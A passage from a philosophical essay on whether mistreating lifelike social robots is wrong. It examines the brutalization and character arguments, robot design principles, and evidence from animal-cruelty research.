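4. So people ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

In this argument, mistreating a robot means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status. Premise 2 is about how regular mistreatment affects most people, so one man who smashes robots for years but stays gentle with his family does not refute it. Premise 3 states a duty that other considerations can outweigh.

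None of this mentions the law. To reach legal protection, the argument needs two further premises:

5. If people ought to avoid some conduct because it endangers others, society has a reason to forbid it or firmly discourage it.
6. Protecting the robots is a better way to reduce the danger than the alternatives, such as not building robots of this kind.
7. So society ought to protect such robots.

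Flattery uses the word "right" for any protection a community gives, including unwritten ones, such as a scholar's right to be called "Doctor" at a university ceremony. Robots could have rights in this sense if people generally understood that one should not kick them. He reports that Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who both write on the moral standing of robots, object to protecting a robot only for our own sake. He answers that they are treating the robot as someone who could have a claim, while the argument starts from the premise that it cannot. This seems right, since the law protects historic buildings for the sake of the public and nobody thinks this slights the buildings.

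In *The Ethical Treatment of Artificially Conscious Robots*, Levy (2009) argues that mistreating robots does harm through its effect on onlookers. Even if a robot feels nothing, children who see their parents scream at it or hit it may come to think that it is acceptable to treat human beings that way too. Levy rejects the comparison with animals because animals suffer. His version of the argument replaces premise 2 with a claim about imitation. It therefore applies to a father who hits a robot in front of his children, even if doing so does not harden him at all, but it gives no reason to object to a man who beats his robot alone.

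Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, replies that children also see their parents shout at a laptop or hit it when it crashes, and we do not expect them to conclude that they may hit people. She thinks a child would draw that conclusion only if the child already put robots in the same class as people. Levy could answer that a child may well put a robot in that class if it talks to her every day. But a child whose father screams at his laptop every evening may also learn that screaming is how adults deal with frustration, and a robot's likeness to a human being would have little to do with that lesson.

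### Suffering, belief or appearance

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), think that comparisons with animals are misleading because animals suffer and robots do not. They allow that future robots might have states that people call suffering, but think the word would only be a metaphor. John Danaher replies in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) that nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, and that behaviour is our best evidence of them even in animals and other people. If a robot behaved just as a suffering animal does, he would treat it as having moral status. People could then owe duties to the robot itself, and would not need an indirect argument to protect it.

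The brutalization argument does not require real suffering, so it could hold even if Johnson and Verdicchio are right that robots cannot suffer. The argument concerns the effect of cruelty on the person who commits it, and an animal's suffering can affect him only through what he perceives and believes. A man who tortures a perfect imitation of a dog, thinking it is real, practises the same cruelty he would practise on a real dog. The effect might still depend on his believing that the suffering is real.

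Sweeney thinks it matters that we believe a yelping dog is in pain but explicitly believe a yelping robot is not. Someone who smashes robots may therefore be forming a habit of smashing things he believes are unfeeling, which would not include people.

Flattery answers that our moral reactions are not very sensitive to such beliefs. He cites an experiment by Riek and colleagues in which people watched videos of someone treating robots harshly and felt more empathy for the humanlike robots than for the machine-like ones. He also mentions soldiers who wanted their own damaged robot repaired rather than replaced. When somebody dismembered hitchBOT, a simple hitchhiking robot, many people expressed moral feelings about it on social media, though they presumably did not think it had suffered.

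He explains premise 2 in three steps. A robot's pained behaviour sets off a moral reaction in the person who mistreats it. Regularly suppressing this reaction weakens it. The person then treats other people worse, because he relies on the same reaction when he has to deal with them without time to deliberate. The examples above support only the first step. They do not show that repeated suppression weakens the reaction, or that the reaction weakens toward human beings.

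The difference between animals and robots matters again here, because a dog's yelp is a true sign of pain and a robot's is a false alarm. If one monitor on a hospital ward keeps beeping when nothing is wrong, a nurse may become slower to respond to all the monitors, or she may learn to ignore only that one. Flattery expects people who mistreat robots to become slower to respond to every sign of pain, while Sweeney expects them to learn which signs are false. Much probably depends on how closely a robot's signs of pain resemble real ones. If so, the danger should increase as robots become harder to tell from people, as Susan Leigh Anderson also says in a passage that Flattery quotes.

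A child who kicks a robot dog because she thinks the kick hurts it is as worrying as a child who kicks a real dog. An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance doesn't believe it feels anything, and he watches its scrambling legs for information. On Sweeney's view he is in no danger of being brutalized, but on Flattery's he may be, if the scrambling makes him wince and he has to get over this to do his job.

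A man who makes his robot dog whimper every evening because he likes the sound is harder to predict. He shares the engineer's belief that the robot feels nothing, and he sees and hears much the same things, but he enjoys the whimper because it sounds like pain. If he became crueller to people and the engineer did not, his belief and the robot's appearance would not explain the difference, so we would have to look to his motive.

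Flattery considers a related suggestion, drawn from Robert Sparrow's work on the rape of robots, that an act against a robot makes the same act against a person more likely only if it represents that act to the person doing it. He replies that the suggestion is false if people have moral reactions to robots without thinking of living beings, even unconsciously. If they always think of living beings, every attack on a lifelike robot meets the condition, and the brutalization argument stands. But the fact that people can pity a robot without thinking of a person does not show that cruelty to a robot leads to cruelty to people without that thought.

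His mechanism also oddly implies that the people most at risk are those who pity the robot and override their pity, because a reaction can wear away only in someone who has it. A man who smashes robots for fun may never have felt anything for them, in which case smashing them doesn't weaken any reaction. A defender can reply that the man once felt something and has already lost it, but to check this, someone would have to have studied him before he started.

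### Dolls, statues and boxers

Dolls, statues and characters in video games look like people too. If looking like a person were enough, the argument would also justify protecting waxworks, which seems absurd. Sweeney observes that we find decapitating teddies distasteful but would not pass a law against it.

Flattery can exclude most of these things because he is concerned with the reactions that people cannot help having when something appears to feel. He regards treating an object as a pet as voluntary, as people did with ordinary rocks in the 1970s and some owners now do with a Roomba vacuum cleaner. A doll that lies still while a child pulls off its arm gives little appearance of feeling. A marble statue gives even less, though it looks much more human than a four-legged robot does. So the resemblance in premise 1 has to be mainly in behaviour.

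Game characters are harder to exclude, since they scream, bleed and beg for mercy. Flattery points out that robots have bodies, which probably affects how we respond to them. But the effect is a matter of degree, and a well-animated character may seem more alive than a cheap toy that squeaks when dropped. Flattery's supporters should accept that the argument covers some game characters if its psychological claims are right. This conclusion is not absurd, because step 4 gives only a reason against mistreating the characters, which the pleasure of the game might outweigh, and a ban on such games would need much more support.

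Boxing is a harder case for the argument. Sweeney mentions it for another purpose, to show that we let children watch two people beat each other severely while a crowd cheers. But a boxer hits a real person who feels pain. If people become crueller by suppressing their reactions to signs of pain, boxers should be at greater risk of becoming crueller than anyone who kicks a robot.

The obvious reply is that a boxer knows his opponent agreed to the fight. But this reply implies that a belief is enough to stop what he does in the ring from affecting how he treats people elsewhere. If believing that a man has consented can do this, it is hard to see why believing that a robot feels nothing could not. Flattery could consistently say instead that boxing does harden boxers, but he would need evidence for it.

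### From a duty to a law

Property law already forbids me to smash my neighbour's robot. Flattery notes that a law based on the brutalization argument would also forbid me to smash my own, as animal cruelty laws forbid me to torment my own dog. Such a law would take away a freedom that owners have with nearly everything else they buy, so premise 5 needs a good defence.

Sweeney examines four arguments for restricting violence toward robots and rejects them all. The main argument is that such violence desensitises people. Like Darling, she warns that cruelty to animals may only be a sign that someone is violent, and she thinks a causal link is even harder to establish for robots. People have long made the same argument about violent video games, and she finds the evidence for it very weak. She adds that hitting a robot might be a safe way to release aggression, though she too has no evidence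 about robots.

Another argument is that such violence distresses onlookers. Sweeney regards a social robot as a machine with a fictional character that we imagine on top of it. On this view, our distress when someone damages it is like our tears at a film, which we may laugh about minutes later. She also thinks that disgust alone is a poor reason for a law, since some people find tattoos repulsive and a liberal society still permits them. The comparison with films is limited because the child in Darling's playground example, unlike a cinema audience, has not chosen to watch.

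A third worry is that people could use robots to practise hurting each other. Sweeney admits that kicking a robot resembles kicking a person much more than pressing a button on a games controller does. But she imagines a self-defence student who has trained only against a robot and now faces a human being, with soft flesh, sweat and warmth. She thinks fighting the robot would have felt more like fighting a standard lamp. She concedes that engineers may one day remove this physical difference, but argues that an emotional one would remain, because the student knows the robot feels no pain. Flattery disputes this same claim about belief. Sweeney also says that we have more reason to fear someone who kills an insect without a thought than someone who needlessly damages his robot. This is hard to accept, because so many harmless people swat flies.

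The final argument is that children need protection from seeing or learning cruelty to robots. Sweeney agrees that we may condemn such behaviour, but points out that the law is only one way to do so. Teaching a child to destroy all her teddies in a series of sacrificial ceremonies, for example, is legal but still bad parenting. This is Sweeney's best reply, because it works even if premise 2 is true. Parents and teachers can discourage cruelty to robots without the threat of punishment. Since Flattery counts firm social norms as a source of rights, he could accept much of this and still say that robots have some rights.

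He considers a further difficulty with premise 5, which is that we do not ban drinking more than a little alcohol or working in a stressful job such as policing, though both also make people more likely to treat others badly. Flattery replies that a law could cover only the most lifelike robots, and that it is always hard to decide how much of morality to enforce. But we can forbid drunk driving and permit drinking because we have some idea how much harm each does. Legislators have no such estimate for mistreating robots. They would also have to consider the possible drawbacks of protecting robots, which Sweeney fears would hold back useful machines such as PARO, a robotic baby seal used as a companion for dementia patients.

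### Building less lifelike robots

Johnson and Verdicchio say that if cruelty to humanlike robots did make people crueller, we could restrict how companies design the robots as well as what people may do to them. Robots don't have to look very human or show any sign of suffering. We have no such choice with animals, and their suffering would be a reason to protect them even if cruelty to them didn't make people crueller.

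The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, had already argued for plainer robots. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she insists that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She thinks builders have a duty to make robots that their owners owe nothing to. A robot should have a mass-produced body and a memory stored elsewhere, so that nobody hesitates to save a human being from a fire instead of the robot, and its makers should avoid giving it a human shape if they can. She says we have obligations regarding robots but not really to them. This is close to Kant's distinction, though she thinks we owe these obligations to society.

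Bryson fears that people will waste time and affection on machines, and that organisations will blame machines for what their own staff decided. She is not worried about brutalization. In her view, people can abuse a robot only as they can abuse a piano, by damaging it wastefully. She suggests that a robot with no capacity to suffer might still detect ill treatment, report it and avoid the person responsible until its owner knows. A robot that reported a kick and moved away would give a cruel person much less to enjoy than one that whimpered.

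Flattery reaches a similar conclusion from the brutalization argument itself. If lifelike robots endanger people by tempting them into cruel habits, a law protecting the robots would protect the source of the danger. He thinks it is better, as a default, to have fewer such robots, which would reduce the danger more effectively than such a law would and avoid a bitter public dispute over robot rights. He therefore proposes the principle "Minimize Sentient Appearance", which says that, other things being equal, designers should give the robots that people will deal with as little appearance of feeling as possible.

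This principle requires more than honesty about what a robot is. Margaret Boden and colleagues proposed that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and Flattery thinks a see-through panel showing the circuits would satisfy their rule. It would not satisfy his, because he believes people react to a robot's cries even when they know it is a machine. He accepts that other reasons can outweigh the principle. A health care robot, for example, may need some lifelike features to do its work.

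Danaher agrees that design could help, but doubts that it would be easy. He thinks that people tend to identify with anything that seems to act by itself, and that a machine that didn't would hardly be a robot. The colonel who stopped the mine-clearing exercise was upset by a robot that looked like a stick insect and did not cry out. Danaher also expects engineers to keep making humanlike robots whatever philosophers or regulators say. Some people have suggested that robots should regularly remind their users that they feel nothing, and he wants this tested carefully. If Flattery is right about how people react, such reminders will have little effect.

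The possibility of plainer robots counts against premise 6, and so against a law that protects robots. It does not affect step 4, because if premise 2 is true, a man who already owns a robot that whimpers still has a reason not to torment it. But anyone who wants a law based on premise 2 has at least as much reason to regulate the manufacturer as the owner.

### The empirical premises

Premises 3 and 5 are moral claims, though applying premise 5 requires knowing how large the danger is. The others depend on facts about people and robots. Flattery knows of no study showing that people who mistreat robots become more likely to mistreat human beings, and points out that no ethics board would approve an experiment to see whether participants went on to assault someone. Danaher adds that violence has many causes, and that it seems naive to expect one of them, such as violence toward robots, to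 have an outsized influence.

Flattery therefore turns to research on animal cruelty as the nearest comparison, since animals, like robots, have bodies and react when someone hurts them. But people who hurt animals generally believe that the animals feel it. Even good evidence that cruelty to animals makes people crueller would apply to robots only if the appearance of suffering is enough to have that effect. Researchers would have to test this separately, using milder outcomes than assault, such as whether participants help a stranger in distress.

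| Empirical claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some robots set off moral reactions in people who know that the robots feel nothing (premise 1 and the start of premise 2). | People hesitate or show distress when someone hurts a lifelike robot, and do so less for an equally expensive plain machine. | The reactions disappear once people understand the robot, or turn out to be worry about breaking something valuable. |
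| Regularly suppressing these reactions weakens them (premise 2). | People who mistreat a robot for weeks react less to its cries than people who hear the same cries without causing them. | Their reactions stay as strong as before, or fade just as much in people who only hear the cries. |
| The weakening spreads to human beings (premise 2). | People whom researchers assign at random to mistreat robots later respond less to human pain than people assigned to treat the robots well. | Large studies over long periods find no difference, or find that the people who mistreated robots are kinder. |
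| The appearance of suffering is enough, without belief in it (premise 2). | The effect on human beings is as strong in people who are sure that the robot feels nothing. | The effect occurs only in people, such as young children, who think that the robot feels. |
| Onlookers copy what they see (Levy's version). | Children who watch an adult hit a robot are rougher with other children than those who watch an adult hit a laptop. | The children are rough only with robots, or the laptop has the same effect. |
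| Protecting robots reduces the danger better than changing their design (premise 6). | Plainer robots provoke as much harmful behaviour as lifelike ones, and rules against mistreating robots reduce it. | Plainer robots remove most of the effect and still do their work. |

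## Cruelty to a robot as a failing of character

The brutalization argument fails if cruelty to robots never spreads to people. According to the character argument, a man who tortures a lifelike robot acts wrongly because of the trait his act shows, even if he never harms anyone. This argument doesn't need psychological evidence that cruelty spreads, but its supporters must explain how an act can be cruel when nothing suffers.

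### Whether cruelty needs a sufferer

In the opinion piece *No, you can't kill a robot*, Derbyshire (2013) argues that nobody can torture a robot, because robots cannot feel. He thinks that trying to torture one, except in jest, makes as much sense as trying to torture a toaster, and that we should not care what happens to either.

He is right that torture needs a victim who suffers, just as murder needs a victim who dies. But we also call people and their motives cruel. A woman who stirs sugar into her husband's tea, believing it to be arsenic, has not poisoned him, but we would still call her murderous. If a man kicks a robot dog because he thinks it will feel pain, his mistake means there is no victim, but his motive is the same as if he had kicked a real dog, so the kick is attempted cruelty. A man who thinks the robot may well feel the kick, and doesn't care, is at least reckless.

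Most people who mistreat robots probably know that the robot feels nothing, so they are not trying to hurt it. But they may enjoy a representation of cruelty, as a man does if he makes a robot dog whimper because the whimper sounds like pain. Derbyshire's toaster is a poor comparison here, because nothing a toaster does represents pain. Cappuccio et al. hold that people who abuse robots damage their own character. They add that social robots differ from other artefacts because they set up a relationship of "pseudo-recognition" with their users, in which the robot appears to acknowledge the person and to respond when the person acknowledges it.

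In *Contractualism and Character*, Carruthers distinguishes brutish cruelty, which is causing suffering for no reason or a trivial one, from sadistic cruelty, which is causing it for its own sake. The distinction helps to show how much of ordinary cruelty could carry over to robots. A driver who leaves a howling dog at the roadside is brutish because he is indifferent to its pain. But someone who knows that a robot feels no pain cannot be indifferent to its pain, and ignoring its cries may show only that he understands the machine. Only sadistic cruelty has a clear counterpart with robots, which is taking pleasure in the imitation of suffering.

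The character argument applies most clearly to someone who attacks a robot and enjoys its cries *as* cries of pain. But people enjoy depicted or simulated cruelty for many reasons. The reader of a murder mystery enjoys the puzzle, and an actor who plays a torturer enjoys playing him well. Someone who takes a hammer to a robot may enjoy the crash and the flying springs, as he would with an old piano.

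### Sparrow on vice and virtue toward robots

In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives three examples to show that many of us already judge people by how they treat robots. In the first, a man buys a realistic robot dog in order to beat and "kill" it. It flinches and cries out as he beats it, and he finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. In the second, a man is always polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and sometimes beats it. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it, and you never find out.

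Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) notes that the loss of property cannot explain our unease, since we may feel it when people abuse their own robots. Sparrow also considers whether what your former partner does in the third case is wrong because it would upset you. He replies that if it were not already wrong, it would be unclear why you should be so upset.

He explains these judgments through virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle whose main question is what sort of person to be. On this view, virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. If only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, that pleasure is part of the vice as well as evidence of it, and a man who takes it is cruel whatever he does to people afterwards.

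The second and third cases are more persuasive than the first because the contempt in them is directed at real people. The owner of the butlers seems to despise black people, and the former partner is acting out an assault on you. The man with the bat may hate dogs, or he may hate nothing and simply enjoy violence. Some people also reason about character more readily than others. When Yang and colleagues asked people about videos of robot abuse, less progressive viewers tended to judge the abuser's character, while more progressive viewers tended to think about the future.

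Sparrow then imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it kindly. He finds nothing here to praise. He concludes that people can show real vice in how they treat robots but not, with rare exceptions, real virtue. He offers two explanations for this asymmetry:

1. We are in general quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, and Sparrow thinks we are right to be, since overlooking a vice does more damage than overlooking a virtue. The difference is clearest when people fail. Attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, however incompetent the attempt, but attempted kindness is not nearly as good as kindness. If someone's efforts to help are hopeless enough, we begin to doubt that he really wanted to help.
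2. Virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works. A wise person knows that kindness is meant to benefit someone and that a robot cannot benefit. Vice does not require wisdom, so the same ignorance doesn't excuse cruelty.

Sparrow admits that the first explanation shows only why kindness to a robot deserves *less* praise, so he needs the second to show that it deserves none. He allows two exceptions. A person who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog may show real kindness to it. A person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for dogs, because the wince is a response to what the robot represents. But Sparrow cannot see patting the robot as an expression of affection for real dogs.

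### Testing the asymmetry

Sparrow ran no experiment, though from presenting his work he thought his intuitions were fairly widely shared. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) carried out the first test in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They randomly assigned 146 American adults to one of ten levels of conduct, from very bad to very good. Each participant read four short stories, at their assigned level, about how someone treated a robot, then rated the person's courage, justice, prudence and temperance, and finally how permissible the conduct was. The average virtue scores were mostly between 2 and 4 out of 10 for the worst conduct and between 7 and 9 for the best. The researchers concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

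Their main evidence is that a cubic curve, which they class as symmetrical, best fitted the relation between the permissibility and virtue ratings. But a cubic curve is symmetrical only about its point of inflection, where its bend changes direction. That point need not lie midway between cruelty and kindness, so the good fit does not show that participants judged the two alike. The quadratic results are a better reason to think they did. If Sparrow's asymmetry held, the scores should climb steeply at the cruel end and level off at the kind end. A quadratic curve can bend in this way, yet it fitted hardly better than a straight line. For courage, it accounted for 49.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 48.9 per cent for the straight line.

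This is only modest evidence against Sparrow. Participants' answers to the three questions about permissibility were inconsistent with one another (the reliability was 0.29, and researchers usually want at least 0.7), and such a noisy measure could hide a bend in the line. Participants also seemed to rate all four virtues on a single scale from bad to good, so they may not have thought about kindness or cruelty in particular. And Sparrow's claim is about how we *should* judge, which a survey of how people do judge can't settle.

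Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, makes the same distinction between how people judge and how they should judge, but uses it against Sparrow. He suggests that if we are slow to praise kindness, perhaps we should praise it more. He also argues that vice, like virtue, requires knowledge, since nobody can deliberately do wrong without understanding what they are doing. Sparrow has a fair answer, because an incompetent torturer who knows almost nothing about pain is still cruel if he wants to cause it.

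Coeckelbergh thinks a person might practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later, just as a pilot acquires real skills in a flight simulator. This comparison is a weaker objection to Sparrow than it looks, because Sparrow denies only that the practice is itself kindness, not that it could make someone kind.

A more serious objection is that if a robot's lack of feeling prevents kindness, it should presumably prevent cruelty as well. Sparrow refuses to call the owner kind on the grounds that the robot feels nothing. This makes the judgment depend on what the robot is like inside, yet Coeckelbergh points out that philosophers turned to virtue ethics partly so that they could judge people's treatment of robots without having to consider this.

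The objection becomes harder to answer if the cruel owner and the kind owner both know that their robots feel nothing. The cruel owner then can't be compared to someone who attempts murder and fails, because an attempted murderer believes that he can kill someone. The kind owner doesn't lack practical wisdom either, since she has no false belief about what the robot needs. Although both are responding to a representation of a dog, one suffering and the other contented, Sparrow judges the cruel owner by his feelings and the kind owner by her results.

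People also express real affection through things that cannot benefit from it. A widow who puts flowers on her husband's grave does not think he can smell them, and nobody calls her deluded. Sparrow could reply that she shows love or respect rather than kindness, because kindness aims at someone's welfare. But the same reasoning applies equally to cruelty, which aims at someone's suffering, so the man with the bat would show contempt or bloodlust rather than cruelty.

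Sparrow can still defend the weaker claim that cruelty to a robot is stronger evidence about a person's character than kindness is. Almost anyone, good or bad, can enjoy stroking a soft robot that purrs, so that enjoyment reveals little about a person. Far fewer decent people would enjoy making it scream. The difference depends on how common each pleasure is, and it does not show that kindness to a robot can never reveal a virtue.

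### The Kantian dog

Coeckelbergh has also made a more general case for protecting social robots without deciding whether they have moral status. He begins with Kant's old dog, whose owner should not shoot it even though, in Kant's view, he owes it nothing. Coeckelbergh asks us to treat a personal social robot as a "Kantian dog" of this sort. He proposes that a robot has "indirect moral standing" if it meets any one of four conditions:

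1. Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as likely to do bad things to human beings.
2. A person has grown attached to the robot. Someone who refrains from hitting a care robot that comforts a patient may do so out of respect for the patient's feelings.
3. A person plays or works with the robot, and the activity is worth continuing. Coeckelbergh compares it with a child's playmate or a blind person's guide dog.
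4. Someone seriously doubts whether the robot has moral status. People have made terrible mistakes about other human beings and about animals, so he thinks it wise to err on the side of caution.

In the terms used so far, "indirect moral standing" means that people have indirect duties regarding the robot; it is not a kind of moral status. Only the first condition concerns character, and it also includes the danger to human beings, which belongs to the brutalization argument. The second and third concern relationships. They would protect a robot from strangers but give its owner no reason to spare it if nobody else cared about it or needed it.

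The fourth condition, which concerns doubt, fits awkwardly with the others. Coeckelbergh calls it indirect because it starts from a human being's uncertainty rather than from a claim to know something about the robot. But the person is uncertain whether the robot itself could be wronged. If it turned out to have moral status, the people who had spared it would have been right to do so for its own sake. He thinks one person's doubt is enough to give a robot some standing, that others may question it, and that widespread doubt would justify more. This seems too generous unless the doubt has to be reasonable, since otherwise one person's doubt about a toaster would give the toaster some standing.

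The first condition has a similar problem. People once saw a woman who lived alone with a cat as a witch, but their opinion did not make her a bad person. Coeckelbergh considers the charge of relativism and denies that anything goes, arguing that societies learn from moral experience that some ways of living are bad for people. A critic could then ask what we have learned from experience about people who smash robots. The answer would have to come either from evidence about how they behave or from an account of vice like Sparrow's.

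### Kant and Carruthers applied to humanlike robots

Neither Kant nor Carruthers discusses social robots in the works considered here, so any verdict about robots must be inferred from what they say about other things. Kant's duty to oneself already covers some inanimate nature, such as crystals, so it is easier to extend to robots than Carruthers's account. A person may love a robot without wanting to use it, and destroying it for fun would then violate the same duty. However, as Timmermann noticed, Kant's lifeless examples never include an artefact. The reasoning would also protect a beautiful clock as much as a robot that screams, so it does not explain what is special about cruelty to a robot.

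Svoboda suggests that repeatedly destroying plants for trivial ends may make a person arrogant, while repeated cruelty to animals may make them malevolent. His principle covers only living organisms, but if we extend it to robots, smashing one for the pleasure of destruction looks more like arrogance than malevolence.

Kant's reason for condemning cruelty to animals is harder to apply to robots. In §17, he argues that cruelty dulls a person's shared feeling of the animal's suffering, and a robot has no suffering to share. His lectures are more helpful. There he calls animals analogues of humanity because their behaviour both resembles ours and springs from similar principles. The behaviour of a robot that begs for mercy often resembles ours more closely than a dog's does, but its begging has a quite different source from ours. A Kantian could therefore hold that enjoying the robot's pleas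 demeans the person who enjoys them, but would be adding to what Kant wrote.

Carruthers condemns Astrid for feeding her grandfather's corpse to the cat because he takes a corpse to be an image of the dead person. He notes that some cultures bury their dead and others burn, embalm or eat them, but none throws a corpse aside like a dead rabbit. A robot built to look like Astrid's grandfather would also be an image of him, so torturing it out of boredom would presumably show a similar failing of character. The motive would still matter, since a technician who cut up the same robot to recycle the metal would show no contempt for anyone.

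His appeal to shared human form has a stranger result. If ignoring a moaning old woman reveals a bad character because she looks and sounds like anyone else in pain, then ignoring a robot that looks and sounds human enough might reveal one too. Because a hen doesn't resemble humans in this way, ignoring the robot's moans might show a worse character than ignoring a hen's distress, even though the hen can suffer and the robot cannot.

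A supporter could regard this as a strength. It would explain why the viewers Yang and colleagues studied were angrier when people attacked the more humanlike robots, and why they turned from talking about property to judging the attackers. If an act is wrong because of what it shows about a person, then attacking a screaming humanoid can be worse than attacking a silent hen, because it can show more about the attacker.

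On Carruthers's theory, a talking mannequin could deserve more protection than a hen in pain. Most critics will see this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, because the theory seems to ignore the hen's pain, which is the most important fact about it. Carruthers could reply that he ranks neither by its worth, since neither has moral status, and that the line between people and machines is as clear as the one between people and animals. But the first reply only restates the claim that animals lack moral status, which many people reject, and the second becomes weaker as robots become more lifelike. His reasoning about human form may be a good guide to what we can infer about a person, but it gives the wrong answer about whether the hen or the mannequin needs more protection.

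### One woman and her robot

Suppose Nora buys a lifelike robot, takes it to her cellar and smashes it with a hammer while it cries out. She knows it feels nothing, and nobody ever finds out. She treats people and animals well, and goes on doing so for the rest of her life.

Derbyshire would find nothing to criticise. Nobody is attached to the robot or works with it, and Nora has no doubts about its moral status, so three of Coeckelbergh's conditions do not apply. The first might apply if it is enough that people *would* think badly of her, but they would be wrong to expect her to hurt anyone. On Carruthers's account, her long record of kindness suggests that her attitude to robots is separable from her attitude to people. If so, smashing the robot does not show that she has failed to become the sort of person others can live with. A Kantian can object if she has dulled her sympathy, but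 her conduct gives us no reason to think she has. If her sympathy is intact, a Kantian would have to object that the act itself is demeaning.

Sparrow's judgment of Nora would depend on what she enjoyed. If she liked the noise and the exercise, she was at most wasteful. If she liked the cries because they sounded like pain, he would call the pleasure cruel despite her good conduct, because a vice consists partly of what a person feels and imagines. Coeckelbergh's reply to Sparrow raises a doubt about this. He asks whether it would even make sense to call an agent virtuous if she were so isolated that she could have no effect on the world. Nora is not isolated, but her enjoyment of the cries never affects how she treats anyone, so it may be more accurate to say that she has one ugly pleasure than that she is a cruel person.

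It is still reasonable to criticise that pleasure. We would think a little less of a kind man if we learned that he laughed in private at recordings of actors pretending to be in agony, even if we did not expect him to hurt anyone. It is harder to say that Nora did something *wrong*, because she failed no one else and only a Kantian can readily explain how she failed herself. A friend who heard about the cellar could fairly be troubled by it, and could also fairly judge Nora more by her twenty years of kindness.

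## Evidence from animal cruelty and violent video games

The story of Nora assumes that she stays kind to people however many robots she smashes, but a legislator cannot assume this about everyone who buys a robot. Few studies have tested directly whether cruelty to robots makes people less kind to each other, so writers on the question draw on older research. Flattery used studies of cruelty to animals, and Sweeney used studies of violent video games.

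Mistreating a robot resembles animal cruelty in that the target reacts in lifelike ways, and it resembles video game violence in that the target feels nothing. The differences matter just as much. A man who beats a dog believes that it feels the blows. He is also breaking the law and a strong social norm, so he was probably unusual before he started. A player is doing what the game requires, usually by pressing buttons and often against enemies who shoot back. If cruelty hardened people in both cases, it would probably harden people who mistreat robots too. If it hardened only people who are cruel to animals, we would not know whether the animal's body or the belief in its pain made the difference.

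### People prosecuted for animal abuse

People who are cruel to animals are more likely than others to be violent to human beings. Few researchers now dispute this, but they disagree about why. Walters (2024), in *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship*, describes the "violence graduation hypothesis", which holds that cruelty to animals leads to later violence against people. According to *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions*, supporters of this hypothesis suggest that young offenders practice their skills on animals, then carry over to people both those skills and the desensitization that Kant feared.

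Arnold Arluke, Jack Levin and two colleagues published the best-known test in 1999. They searched the records of an animal protection society in Massachusetts for people prosecuted between 1975 and 1986 for intentionally hurting an animal, for example by beating, stabbing or burning it. They found 153, all but seven of them male. They matched these people with 153 neighbours of the same sex and similar age and social class, and then looked up everyone's criminal record. Gullone (2011), in *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework*, gives the results:

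| Offence on record | Animal abusers | Matched neighbours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 37% | 7% | 5.3 |
| Property crime | 44% | 11% | 4.0 |
| Public disorder | 37% | 12% | 3.1 |
| Any offence besides the animal abuse | 70% | 22% | 3.2 |

The animal abusers were five times as likely as their neighbours to have a record of violence, but they were also four times as likely to have a record of property crime, and they had more drug offences. The ratio for violence is somewhat higher than the others, but only about eleven neighbours had a record of violence, so I would not conclude much from that difference.

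A defender of Kant could fairly attribute the thefts to blunted sympathy, which makes it easier to steal from people as well as to hit them. But blunted sympathy doesn't explain the drug offences, which seldom require anyone to ignore another person's pain.

Arluke and his colleagues also found that animal abuse was no more likely to come before the other offences than after them, although it should usually come first if people graduate from hurting animals to hurting human beings. Hensley, Tallichet and Dutkiewicz (2009), in *Recurrent Childhood Animal Cruelty*, point out two weaknesses in this finding. Arluke's team could not get records for anyone under 17, so they would have missed a boy who tortured cats at ten and assaulted someone at twenty. They also counted single acts of cruelty, although repeated cruelty may be what hardens people.

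Hensley and his co-authors therefore surveyed 180 prison inmates about their childhoods. Repeated cruelty to animals in childhood predicted repeated violence to people later, but race, education and the kind of place where the inmate grew up did not. The survey addresses both of their complaints about the earlier study, but it relies on prisoners' memories, and those three background factors don't cover the most obvious rival explanations. An inmate who was cruel to animals as a boy may also have been beaten at home, or may already have been fighting other children.

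Even if cruelty to animals reliably came first, that would not show that it causes the later violence, because a small boy can hurt a cat long before he is strong enough to hurt an adult. Stephen Kellert and Alan Felthous, who interviewed criminals about their childhoods in the 1980s, observed that children often find it easier to be violent toward an animal than toward a parent or sibling. Among children with conduct problems, the cruelty does not clearly come first. Gullone cites a review in which the median age for the first act of cruelty to an animal was six and a half, compared with six for fighting and seven for bullying.

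Two meta-analyses published in 2013 tested whether cruelty to animals is linked to violence in particular. The first pooled 14 studies and found that violent prisoners and patients were more likely than non-violent ones to have been cruel to animals. This seems to favour graduation, but the studies had not controlled for other differences between the two groups. The second pooled five other studies and found that cruelty to animals was as closely linked to non-violent offending as to violent offending in all-male and mixed samples.

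*Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* reports that the studies supporting the idea that people graduate from animal cruelty to violence against humans used small, unrepresentative samples, and that work with larger datasets has not supported it. The Animal Legal Defense Fund has reason to stress the danger, but its factsheet *Animal Cruelty’s Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) also says that people do not always progress in this way. According to the factsheet, most research suggests instead that animal cruelty is one of several kinds of antisocial behaviour that the same person may engage in.

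### A common disposition

The main alternative to the graduation hypothesis is that the same disposition makes some people cruel to animals, violent to other people and inclined to disregard rules in general. *Harnessing RSPCA Stakeholder Expertise to Co-Produce a Complex Intervention* calls this the "deviance generalisation hypothesis" and lists bullying, delinquency and substance misuse among the behaviours that accompany harm to animals.

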